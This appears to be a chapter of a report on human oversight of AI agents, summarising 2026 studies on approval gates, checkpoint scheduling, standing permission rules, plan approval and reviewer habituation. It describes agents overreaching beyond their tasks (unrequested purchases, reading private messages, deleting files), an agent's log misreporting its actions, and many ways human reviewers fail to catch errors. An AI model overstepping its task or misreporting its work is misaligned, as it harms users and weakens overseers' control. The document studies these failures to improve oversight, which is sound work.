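### Where to check within a long task

The gate rule treats each action separately, but an early mistake in a long task can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied when an agent should stop and ask the user to confirm its work so far. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and emailing it. After a practice task in which they checked each step, participants checked only at the end, and seven of the eight were dissatisfied with this.

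Participants mostly handled errors the same way. They compared the final result with what they wanted (confirmation), read through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first error (diagnosis), told the agent how to fix it (correction), and waited while it repeated the remaining steps (redo). They reached the correction step in 33 of the 40 trials. Twice, with the invoices, they preferred to download the file and fix it themselves.

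Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that minimises the user's expected time. It works as follows:

1. For each step, the designer estimates the chance $p_k$ that the agent gets it right and the time needed to confirm, diagnose, correct and redo it.
2. The model assumes that after one wrong step, everything that follows is wrong until somebody corrects it.
3. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step $i$, and the next check comes after step $j$. The work is still right with probability $P = p_{i+1} \cdots p_j$. The first error is at step $m$ with probability $q_m = p_{i+1} \cdots p_{m-1}(1-p_m)$.
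4. The expected remaining time is then

$$T(i,j) = t_{\text{confirm}} + P \cdot V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} q_m \left[ D_m + C_m + R_m + V(m-1) \right]$$

Here $D_m$ is the time to inspect the steps up to the error, $C_m$ the time to explain the correction, and $R_m$ the time to redo the steps from $m$ to $j$. $V(j)$ is the shortest expected time from step $j$ to the end.

5. A program calculates these times backwards from the last step, where there is always a check, and picks the best next check for every starting point. If the agent changes its plan after a correction, the program calculates again.

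Under one model for scheduling confirmations, checks are more frequent when the agent is unreliable and less frequent when confirming takes a long time. In a simulated 16-step task, the model schedules a check at nearly every step if the agent gets at most 70% of steps right, and only at the end if it gets 99% right.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. With intermediate checks, the average time fell from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds (13.54%). Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end.

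Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The average mostly reflects runs with errors, because six of each person's seven trials contained a planted error. On a run without errors, extra checks only add time. At the assumed accuracy of 87.5% to 93% per step, the agent would complete only about a third of these tasks without an error. Checks would save less time with a more reliable agent.

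The experiment also doesn't show that the model's exact timing matters to people, because participants never tried another schedule with intermediate checks, such as one every four steps. Zhou and colleagues made that comparison only in simulation, where the model's schedule did slightly better than the best of several schedules with randomly placed checks.

For office work, the model's most serious omission is harm that can't be undone. The model measures only time and assumes the agent can repair an error by repeating the step. If the mailbox agent has sent 40 customers the wrong price, repeating the step sends them a second email but doesn't remove the first. Zhou and colleagues give an email to the wrong recipient and a permanently deleted file as examples of this omission, and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. The model also assumes that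 a user who checks always finds the error, but participants in the paper's first study missed it in one in five of the 40 trials.

The two approaches can work together. The model could place checks among steps that the agent can repeat, such as matching customers to invoices and drafting the 40 replies. A gate would come before the agent sends the first reply, whatever schedule the model recommends. Checking the first few drafts would still be useful, because it would reveal a wrong price list before the agent had used it in all 40.

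### Approving actions in groups

If the agent drafts all its actions before sending any, a person can also approve several together. Suppose the agent proposes 40 corrections to customer records, and a mistake in any one would cost €40. With the earlier values for the other quantities, reviewing each correction separately would cost €1.15 and prevent €0.48 of loss. If the shift lead can check the whole list in ten minutes, the review costs about €0.13 per correction and the gate as a whole €0.27. The gate then saves more than it costs, provided that she still catches at least 34% of the errors.

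Whether a reviewer checks each change before approving a list will depend on the list. Forty changes of the same kind, with old and new values side by side, are fairly easy to scan. If a list mixes spelling corrections with two new bank account numbers, the reviewer could easily approve the account numbers along with the rest, so the harness should request approval for them separately. Shorter lists probably help as well. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, each intermediate check took 38% less time than a check at the end, because people had to consider only the latest steps.

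She should be able to refuse one correction and still approve the other 39. Otherwise, a single error makes her choose between a missed stop (letting a harmful action through) and 39 false stops (holding up proper ones). Her approval should cover only the exact items and values on her screen. If the agent later adds a forty-first correction or changes one of the 40, the harness has to request approval again. A button that allows "all record changes today" is really a standing rule, because it approves actions that nobody has seen yet.

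### When nobody answers

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes the cost of waiting for an answer in its model of agents that share a busy person's attention. If the person answers in any period with probability $a$, the expected wait is $1/a$ periods. Suppose the shift lead has a one in four chance of answering in any hour, and each hour's delay costs €0.50. The average wait of four hours raises the cost of the gate from €1.15 to €3.15, which is still worth paying for the €500 reply. If her chance of answering in an hour falls to one in twelve, the wait adds €6 and the gate is no longer worth its cost, so the company needs a second reviewer more than a different rule.

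When the time limit runs out, the harness should choose the option with the lower expected cost. Running an action without review has an expected cost of $pL$, which is €10 for the reply. If leaving a proper reply unsent until the next day costs €5, holding the reply has an expected cost of $0.98 \times 5$, or €4.90, so the harness should hold it. Archiving a message without review has an expected cost of only €0.04, so the agent can go ahead.

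The comparison can change with the deadline. If the customer will miss a payment unless she hears back today, and that would cost €50, holding the reply has an expected cost of €49 and sending it looks better. Before sending it unchecked, the harness should ask a second person to review it, which costs €1. For deletions and changes to bank account numbers, the safe default is to do nothing, because somebody can still delete a record tomorrow but may never recover a wrong payment.

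*CATWAY* (2026) compares the expected costs of a robot executing a request, asking about it or refusing it, and resolves ties in favour of asking. If a request is either clear or unsafe, its cost values make asking better than executing once the chance that the request is unsafe is just over 5%. An office agent that follows this rule still needs a default for each action it asks about, because asking settles nothing until somebody replies.

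Time limits should run only during working hours. A late approval may be out of date. If the customer has written again since the agent drafted its reply, or somebody has changed her record, the harness should discard the approval, fetch the current record and ask the agent for a new draft.

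## Which way of sharing control stops the most unwanted actions?

An approval gate is worth the trouble only if the person reviewing actions refuses enough of the wrong ones. How many they refuse depends partly on what they decide in advance, what software decides for them, and what they see while the agent works. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of sharing control on everyday tasks. People who approved every action stopped about 60% of the agent's overreach. People with an automated reviewer, a model that decides which actions may run and which must go to a person, stopped 54%. People who wrote standing rules beforehand stopped only about 40%.

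### Three designs for one simulated day

In August 2026, Yan used an online testing service to recruit adults in the United States who did not work in the software industry. The analysis covers 113 of them. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day, which began with an inbox and a calendar, then included a trip to the airport and ended with some tidying up.

The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven belonged to the task, such as replying to a dinner invitation and moving an advertising email to the bin. The other seven were overreach:

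- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding travel insurance for $12
- buying a lounge pass for $25
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was travelling

All participants saw the same plain descriptions, with the data, recipient or amount involved. The groups differed in who decided, and when:

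- **Approve every action (34 people).** Participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated reviewer (44 people).** Before the experiment, a language model had compared each action with the task. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Own standing rules (35 people).** Before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. "Ask" meant that they would allow or deny the action when it came up. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

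| Average per person | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach actions that ran, out of 7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). A person could block all overreach by refusing everything, so Yan also measured the share of required actions that went through. It was 94.1% when people had to approve each action, 96.9% with the automated reviewer, and also high under the rules.

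The rules cut requests by about 40% compared with approving everything, but they didn't reliably save time. The adjusted saving was 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the saving to grow in longer use, because people set their rules only once.

Participants in all three groups felt strongly in control, with no reliable difference between the rules and either alternative. A company that asks staff whether they feel in control of the agent would therefore learn little about which design protects it better.

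### Most of the rules said "ask"

The 35 people in the rules group wrote 140 rules, and 114 of them were "ask". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. Under an "ask" rule, the person still has to decide about each action when it comes up.

The participants in this group faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules stopped 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 went to the participants, who approved 133. So 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran had a person's explicit approval.

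When the rules decided an action without asking the user, they blocked twice as many overreach actions as they allowed. The rules group did worse overall because of its choices at the approval screen, where it approved 66.8% of the overreach it saw, compared with 40.3% among people who reviewed every action and 46.1% among those with the automated reviewer. If the rules group had approved each of the seven actions as often as the people who reviewed every action, it would have blocked about 61% of overreach, roughly matching them.

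The experiment doesn't show why they approved more. Selection could be part of the reason, since people who had chosen "never" for private data did not see those requests, and the people who did see them were probably more willing to agree. But selection can't be the whole reason, because only four people chose anything other than "ask" for spending money. Even if all four would have refused the travel insurance, 54% of the group would still have bought it, compared with 35% of those who approved everything. Perhaps people who had just written a rule felt they had already been careful, though Yan didn't test this.

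Participants also departed from their earlier answers. Before the day began, they answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant said "never" to an action, then set the rule for its category to "ask", and later received the request. Participants approved 24 of these requests, though some may have had good reasons once they saw the details.

Broad categories caused some of the trouble. "Delete something" covered deleting the advertising email and a duplicate itinerary, which were both part of the task, but also permanently deleting the timesheet. Yan's totals imply that five people chose "allow" for the whole category. Another 17 approved the request to delete the timesheet, so 22 of 35 lost it, compared with 12 of the 34 who had to approve each action. The example protocol avoids this mistake by having separate rules for archiving a message and deleting a customer record.

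Narrower categories wouldn't have solved the whole problem, though. Both actions that touched private data were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking any required work. But participants didn't know that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

### What the comparison can support

The automated reviewer had an easy task in this experiment. It sent every overreach action to a person, which a reviewer in daily use may not manage, and overreach actions ran in its group only because participants approved them. If the software had refused all ten actions the reviewer flagged, it would have stopped all seven overreach actions, but also three of the eleven required ones, including the ride to the airport. As the reviewer gets better at spotting overreach, the result depends more on what happens to the actions it flags.

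Some of the overreach may also have been welcome. Among people asked to approve every action, 88% allowed the call to the airport, and the user of a personal assistant is free to accept a helpful extra. Yan measured whether actions went beyond the task, not whether people would regret them. Without the phone call, the groups blocked about 68%, 60% and 45% of overreach, so the ranking stays the same. In an office, however, the person approving often isn't free to extend the task. A shift lead who approves a refund above her limit has made a mistake even if she thinks the refund is a good idea.

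The study has a single author, and participants spent about eleven minutes on a simulation in which they could not lose money or data. Yan first assigned people to groups at random, but later recruited more people for the rules group only, to even out the numbers. This probably didn't create the result, because the gaps were larger in the initial sample (25.0 and 19.0 points), though that sample had only 16 people in the rules group. After a strict correction for multiple tests, the difference from approving everything remained statistically significant (p = 0.0089), but the difference from the automated reviewer did not (p = 0.0679). Yan also built a program that labels tools by their consequences, but the experiment used fixed labels, so the program's errors did not affect the results.

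There is fairly good evidence that these rules protected people less than approving each action did, but only weak evidence that they protected people less than the automated reviewer did. The experiment doesn't show that standing rules are a bad idea in general, because participants wrote coarse rules for a day they hadn't seen yet. A records owner who knows the database can write better rules, and has a reason to choose "never" where a colleague facing one plausible request might approve it.

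Yan suggests showing people which actions they would be asked to approve, and how often, before they choose "ask". Software could also propose narrower rules from past decisions. If the shift lead has approved ten routine replies to the same supplier, the harness could offer to send such replies without asking, while messages to new recipients still wait for approval. She would have to confirm the new rule. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, similar to the ten-minute delay on address changes in the example protocol.

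### Approving a plan instead of single actions

Yan's assistant proposed the same seven overreach actions to everybody, so no design could reduce the number of attempts. With a real agent, how a person hands over the work may change what the agent tries to do.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, studied this question with 48 people who supervised screen-operating agents on live websites. They classified each way of supervising by how the person delegates the work and how engaged they are while the agent runs. In the mailbox example, the shift lead could agree a plan for the whole morning or hand over one message at a time. Either way, she could follow every step or wait until she is needed.

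Chen and colleagues compared four strategies and found that agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based ones. Those strategies did not improve people's success at stopping a problematic action as much once it was visible. Overall, the choice of strategy more reliably affected whether people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected them.

Two quantities make the difference clearer. If an agent attempts $r$ unwanted actions and the person stops a share $s$ of them, the number that take effect is

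$$r(1-s)$$

Suppose the mailbox agent attempts ten unwanted actions a week and the shift lead stops 40% of them, so six take effect. If a better plan halves the attempts, only three take effect, although she is no more attentive than before. To get the same result without a plan, she would have to stop 70%. (These numbers only illustrate the formula.)

A plan can plausibly reduce attempts at unwanted actions because it brings out misunderstandings before the agent acts on them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of software developers, describes "co-planning", in which developers draft plans with an agent so that it picks up the key requirements, stays closer to what they want and is easier to check later.

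Suppose the agent proposes to answer the address change requests, draft replies about invoices and refund any overcharge below €50. The shift lead never meant it to issue refunds, so she strikes out that line, which stops every refund the agent would have attempted that morning. If she approved actions one at a time instead, she would have to refuse each refund, and she might let one through because the customer's complaint sounded fair.

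As Zhu and Cai point out, approving the plan wouldn't catch a wrong customer number in a later tool call. Plan approval is therefore better suited to catching mistakes about what the agent should do at all, and action approval to catching mistakes in the details of a single step.

People may also assume that an agent will do what its plan says. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers assume this of coding agents, but an agent can depart from its plan when a tool fails or a message contains something unexpected. For the shift lead's correction to bind the agent, the harness would have to compare each tool call with the approved plan and hold any refund that isn't in it.

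*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends organising the interface around the user's "mandate", meaning her expectations of how the agent should carry out the task. She would oversee changes to the mandate as they arise instead of approving each action. If an agent that may only answer invoice questions tries to issue a refund, she would see that it is requesting a new power. Such a request is more informative than "Issue refund of €35?" and would come up less often. Yan's results are a reason for caution, because every overreach action in that experiment was also an addition to the task, and many people agreed to it. However, the descriptions there didn't point out that the action went beyond the task, so fewer people might agree if the request made this clear.

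The study by Chen and colleagues has the advantage of using real websites, where an agent can respond to the person's instructions. With 48 people and four strategies, it can't show how much a plan would help in an office. Participants didn't rate any one strategy best on every measure, and the clearest differences, in trust, depended on the context.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

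Many products let a person watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using 16 shopping, social media and video sites they had built. Each site contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users into choices they may not want, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to sharing personal data.

Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, OpenAI's web agent. In the supervised tasks, they watched recordings of the agent and could pause them. Letting the recording run counted as approval, and skipping the task as disagreement.

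Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they supervised. The rate was higher with supervision in ten tasks, lower in two, and 100% either way in the other four. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, which counts the four ties as improvements. Each rate for a single task comes from only about eleven people, so one person's choice moves it by roughly nine points.

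The comparison is with people working alone, not with the agent working alone, and this changes what the gain means. In an earlier part of the study, Operator did the tasks without a supervisor. It avoided the manipulation on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. On the 11 sites that it had handled alone, supervised avoidance was above 90%. On the five where it had asked, the rates were much lower:

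| Manipulative design | Avoided alone | Avoided while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Consent box ticked in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded consent | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Relevant information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Some of the benefit of supervision may thus have come from good choices by the agent that the person only had to leave alone. People helped most with the two consent boxes but often let the manipulation succeed in the other three tasks. Even when an agent stops and asks at the right moment, the person still has to recognise the problem.

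Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen and missed manipulation elsewhere on the site. Participants said they had noticed no manipulative design in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. One participant accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags and realised only on returning to the site that the bags might be too small. The agent was also hard to follow because the screen showed its text in one panel and its actions in another. Eight people described switching between the two, and thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

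People could avoid manipulation without noticing it because they often abandoned a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Abandoning the task was a sensible precaution, but it left the task undone. The measure includes missed stops but not false stops, in the terms used for approval gates. A shift lead who halted every odd-looking reply would prevent some mistakes but leave many customers waiting.

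Operator and the other agents in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so their own mistakes are weak evidence about current products. The narrowing of attention probably depends less on the model. In an office, a shift lead might carefully read the invoice the agent has opened and never look at the other one in the customer's file.

### Why more involvement can fail to help

The three experiments measured different things, so their percentages can't be ranked against one another.

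| | Yan | Chen and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 113 | 48 | 22 |
| What the researchers varied | Who makes each decision, and when | How people delegate and how engaged they are | Whether people work alone or watch an agent |
| What counted as failure | An action outside the task runs | The agent takes a problematic action, or the person fails to correct it | The manipulation succeeds |
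| The agent's behaviour | The same script for everybody | Live | Recorded in advance |

Only live agents could attempt fewer unwanted actions under one arrangement than under another. In the other two experiments, the agent's behaviour was fixed, so people could improve the outcome only by refusing or abandoning something.

Being involved gives a person the chance to refuse an action, but she also has to recognise which actions to refuse. In Yan's experiment, the participants who had to approve every action received the most requests and blocked the most overreach, yet four in ten overreach actions still ran, each with a participant's approval. The other two groups received almost the same number of requests (10.0 and 10.9 per person) but blocked quite different shares of overreach. In the study by Chen and colleagues, whether participants intervened likewise depended on both the controls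 they had and whether a risky moment stood out as needing their judgement.

Active supervision isn't a reliable sign of judgement either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising coding agents inspected code and ran tests, but often didn't check the assumption the result depended on.

Requiring a person to approve every action may also work less well over a full working day than it did in Yan's experiment, where people made 18 decisions in a few minutes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending too many actions to a tiring reviewer can reduce safety. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recalled being quite concerned about permissions at first, but less so once the requests began to look alike. The shift lead in the mailbox example would face 300 replies a day, so she might refuse overreach less often than Yan's participants did.

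For the example company, it makes sense to use the shift lead's attention where it can change the outcome. The records owner could set "never" for deleting customer records and exporting the customer list, and the harness would refuse both without asking anybody. The shift lead could agree a plan each morning and strike out whatever the agent shouldn't attempt. During the day, she would receive approval requests for replies that need judgement, changes to bank account numbers and anything outside the plan, with a note of what is unusual. None of the three experiments tested this combination, so the company would have to measure how well it works.

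The number of requests an employee answers would be a poor measure of how many unwanted actions she stops. If she has approved 400 in a row, the agent may have made no mistakes, or she may have stopped reading the requests. A second employee could find out which by checking a sample of the 400.

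## Do reviewers notice an agent's mistakes, and does their attention last?

Rechecking a sample of approved actions shows whether a reviewer missed something, but not why. Experiments are better at explaining misses, because the researchers know which results are wrong and can watch people check them. But experiments usually cover a single session, so they reveal little about how well someone checks after months of reviewing. Records of real use cover months, but usually nobody knows which approved actions were mistakes.

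### Checking the work of a web agent

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft interface for supervising an agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files. It combines several controls that a protocol can use:

- **Shared planning:** the user can edit the agent's plan before it starts.
- **Takeover:** the user can take control of the browser at any time.
- **Action approval:** the agent needs the user's consent before an irreversible action.
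- **Final check:** the agent ends with an answer and a summary of how it got there.

The user also sees a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps, reasons and results. In Magentic-UI, the trace consists of the plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with this system, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could use all the controls.

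| Task | Finished attempts | Wrong | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in the shopping cart | 9 | 1 | The log listed three added items, but the cart held two |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 | The agent usually didn't scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | The agent most often guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find |

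The agent guessed the child's price in six attempts. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Ticket prices also changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different solution, such as using the average or the weekend price. The right answer for part of the task therefore depended on a preference that nobody had given the agent.

The participant with the wrong pizza order did read the log and believed it, but a log line is only the agent's account of what it did. In the example mailbox, reviewers could trust "address updated" more if the harness read the new address back from the database and displayed it.

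### A clearer display and more confidence in wrong answers

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, used them to judge the agent's answers to tasks it had already finished.

| Display | Main content | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
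|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The sequence of the agent's actions | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | The answer with a short explanation, linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | The task's requirements, ticked if met, and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. People's explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. The same could easily happen with the mailbox agent, because "Found customer, fetched invoice, drafted reply" is the right sequence even when the agent has found the wrong customer.

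For the last study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and had about five minutes for each. Half of the answers were wrong.

The results use Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace (g = −0.65). Over all answers, they were only about 12 seconds faster with the new display (g = −0.29). Accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1% (g = 0.18), or two more correct judgements out of 48. But when people missed an error, their average confidence on a seven-point scale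 was 4.82 with the new display, compared with 3.64 with the ordinary trace (g = 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.88).

The averages for accepted answers point to a further problem:

| Confidence when accepting an answer | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was right | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| The answer was wrong | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the ordinary trace, people had more doubts about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones. With the new display, that difference disappeared. A company's rule that the shift lead should ask a colleague whenever she feels unsure only works if she feels less sure about bad drafts than about good ones. The numbers are small and the intervals wide, so the effect may be weaker than it looks.

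Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be part of the cause. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. In an office, ticks should come from checks that don't rely on the model, such as checking whether the invoice number belongs to the customer who wrote in.

The list of assumptions seems more worth copying, since participants praised it and a few used it to find errors. For the change of address, the list could read "Assumes the sender is the customer in Leeds. Another customer has the same name." The shift lead would then know what to check.

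Even the 77% may be too high an estimate for daily work. Participants could use the web freely, and many checked the answer by doing the task themselves, which a reviewer with 300 replies a day won't do.

### Mistakes that pass the available checks

*Looks Fine to Me* describes an experiment in which 36 people who knew at least basic Python each did six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a "blatant" defect, which made the supplied checks fail and came with a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two it had a "silent" defect, which the checks did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

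Participants easily identified the blatant defects but resolved only 28 of 71 silent ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the code they handed over at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was close to office work. The code was supposed to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this mistake. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

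The researchers recorded how far participants got with each silent defect:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk that came from the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

(Participants resolved two more defects by other routes.) The largest loss comes between the first two rows. Participants often checked in a way that couldn't have revealed the defect, so telling reviewers to be more careful would probably not help much. A shift lead can read a draft reply three times for tone and spelling without noticing that it quotes another customer's invoice. "Compare the postcode in the message with the one on the record" is a better instruction.

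Reviewers who knew the work better resolved more silent defects. Beginners in Python resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The rate also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so 39% is not a general detection rate for reviewers.

#### Can software tell when a reviewer is paying attention?

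Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing. If such signals revealed a lapse in attention, software could warn the reviewer in time.

People's eyes rested on fewer points per minute in tasks where they resolved the silent defect than in tasks where they missed it. But the pattern was reversed among the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other. Heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish resolved defects from missed ones.

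Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether people had resolved the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they resolved the defect (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that measures attention by clicks and keystrokes could therefore penalise its most careful reviewers.

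#### How long a warning lasts

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a blatant one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the evidence is weak. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for office work, because someone reviewing a mailbox agent that is right 98% of the time will usually see many good drafts between mistakes.

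The effect of feedback may last longer. Halfway through, participants saw how well their first three solutions had worked. They resolved 28% of silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. They did extra checking on about 91% of tasks both before and after, but afterwards more of it was aimed at something that could be wrong. Practice could explain some of the gain. Confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

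#### Taking part along the way

A review of finished work may also come too late for some errors. In a small, 16-person study of spreadsheet work, taking part step by step exposed errors that a later review would have missed. This is plausible, because someone who watches a formula being written can see which column it uses, while the finished total may look normal. It also fits the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which checks during a task saved the most time when the error came early.

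Participating also takes time, and a shift lead who followed every step of every reply could write the replies herself in about the same time. Participating makes more sense for a long task with one important result, such as a monthly list of refunds.

### Approvals over several months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied how reviewers change as they gain experience. They used 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review one another's proposed changes. Each person had reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents. A GitHub reviewer can approve a change, ask for corrections or just leave a comment.

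The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half, and requests for corrections fell. Between the first and the last tenth of people's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

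The change differed between agents:

| Agent | Reviewers | Change in approval rate, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only the figure for Copilot is clearly different from zero.

#### Habituation or earned trust?

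Habituation means responding less to something because it has become familiar. Yu and colleagues think it explains their results better than earned trust does, though they don't rule trust out. They also consider a growing backlog as a possible explanation, since the typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

Some simpler explanations for the rise in approvals of agents' changes don't fit the evidence. The approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' changes didn't get smaller, so they probably weren't getting easier to review. A reviewer's own experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is some evidence against the idea that approvals rose only because the agents improved.

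Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.556). This is the main argument for habituation, but it is weaker than it seems, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to write about, however carefully she reads. If the agents improved, or if people learned which tasks to give them, approvals would rise and comments would fall without any loss of attention. All four agents received updates during the period, and the study did not measure the quality of their code. In addition, more than half of the reviews in the last tenth still ended without approval.

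The quantities from the gate rule show why an approval rate can't settle the question. If a share $p$ of actions is wrong, the reviewer catches a share $d$ of those, and she refuses a share $f$ of the proper ones, her approval rate is

$$(1-p)(1-f) + p(1-d)$$

Suppose the shift lead refuses 3% of proper replies. The table compares a better agent with a less attentive reviewer, for 300 drafts a day. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

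| | At the start | The agent improves | The reviewer tires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts that are wrong ($p$) | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Wrong drafts she catches ($d$) | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Approval rate | 91% | 94% | 94% |
| Wrong replies sent per day | 12 | 6 | 21 |

The approval rate rises to 94% in both cases, but customers receive half as many wrong replies in one and almost twice as many in the other.

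Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, rechecking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers changes in their approval rate alongside the defects found later. These precautions are sensible under either explanation. But with rotation, a reviewer who rarely works on the mailbox will know less about its customers, and knowledge of the work helped people find silent defects.

### What people do when they can stop approving

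By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how this changes as users gain experience. It also covers Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build the Claude models into their own products.

| Measure | Source of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | Claude Code | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions; over 40% by 750 sessions |
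| Turns that the user interrupts | Claude Code | 5% for users with about 10 sessions; about 9% for more experienced users |
| Tool calls with at least one apparent safeguard | Public API | 80% |
| Tool calls with a person apparently involved | Public API | 73% |
| Tool calls that appear irreversible | Public API | 0.8% |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. The API figures come from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls.

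Anthropic was measuring its own products, and it used its own model, Claude, to label the API data. Claude judged from the context of each call whether a person was involved and whether the action could be undone. When Anthropic checked some of these labels by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes marked a person as involved when none was, so it treats the estimate as an upper bound. But a customer's staff may also review an agent's work in ways that don't show up in the data. The 73% covers many forms of involvement, not only approval of individual actions. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones.

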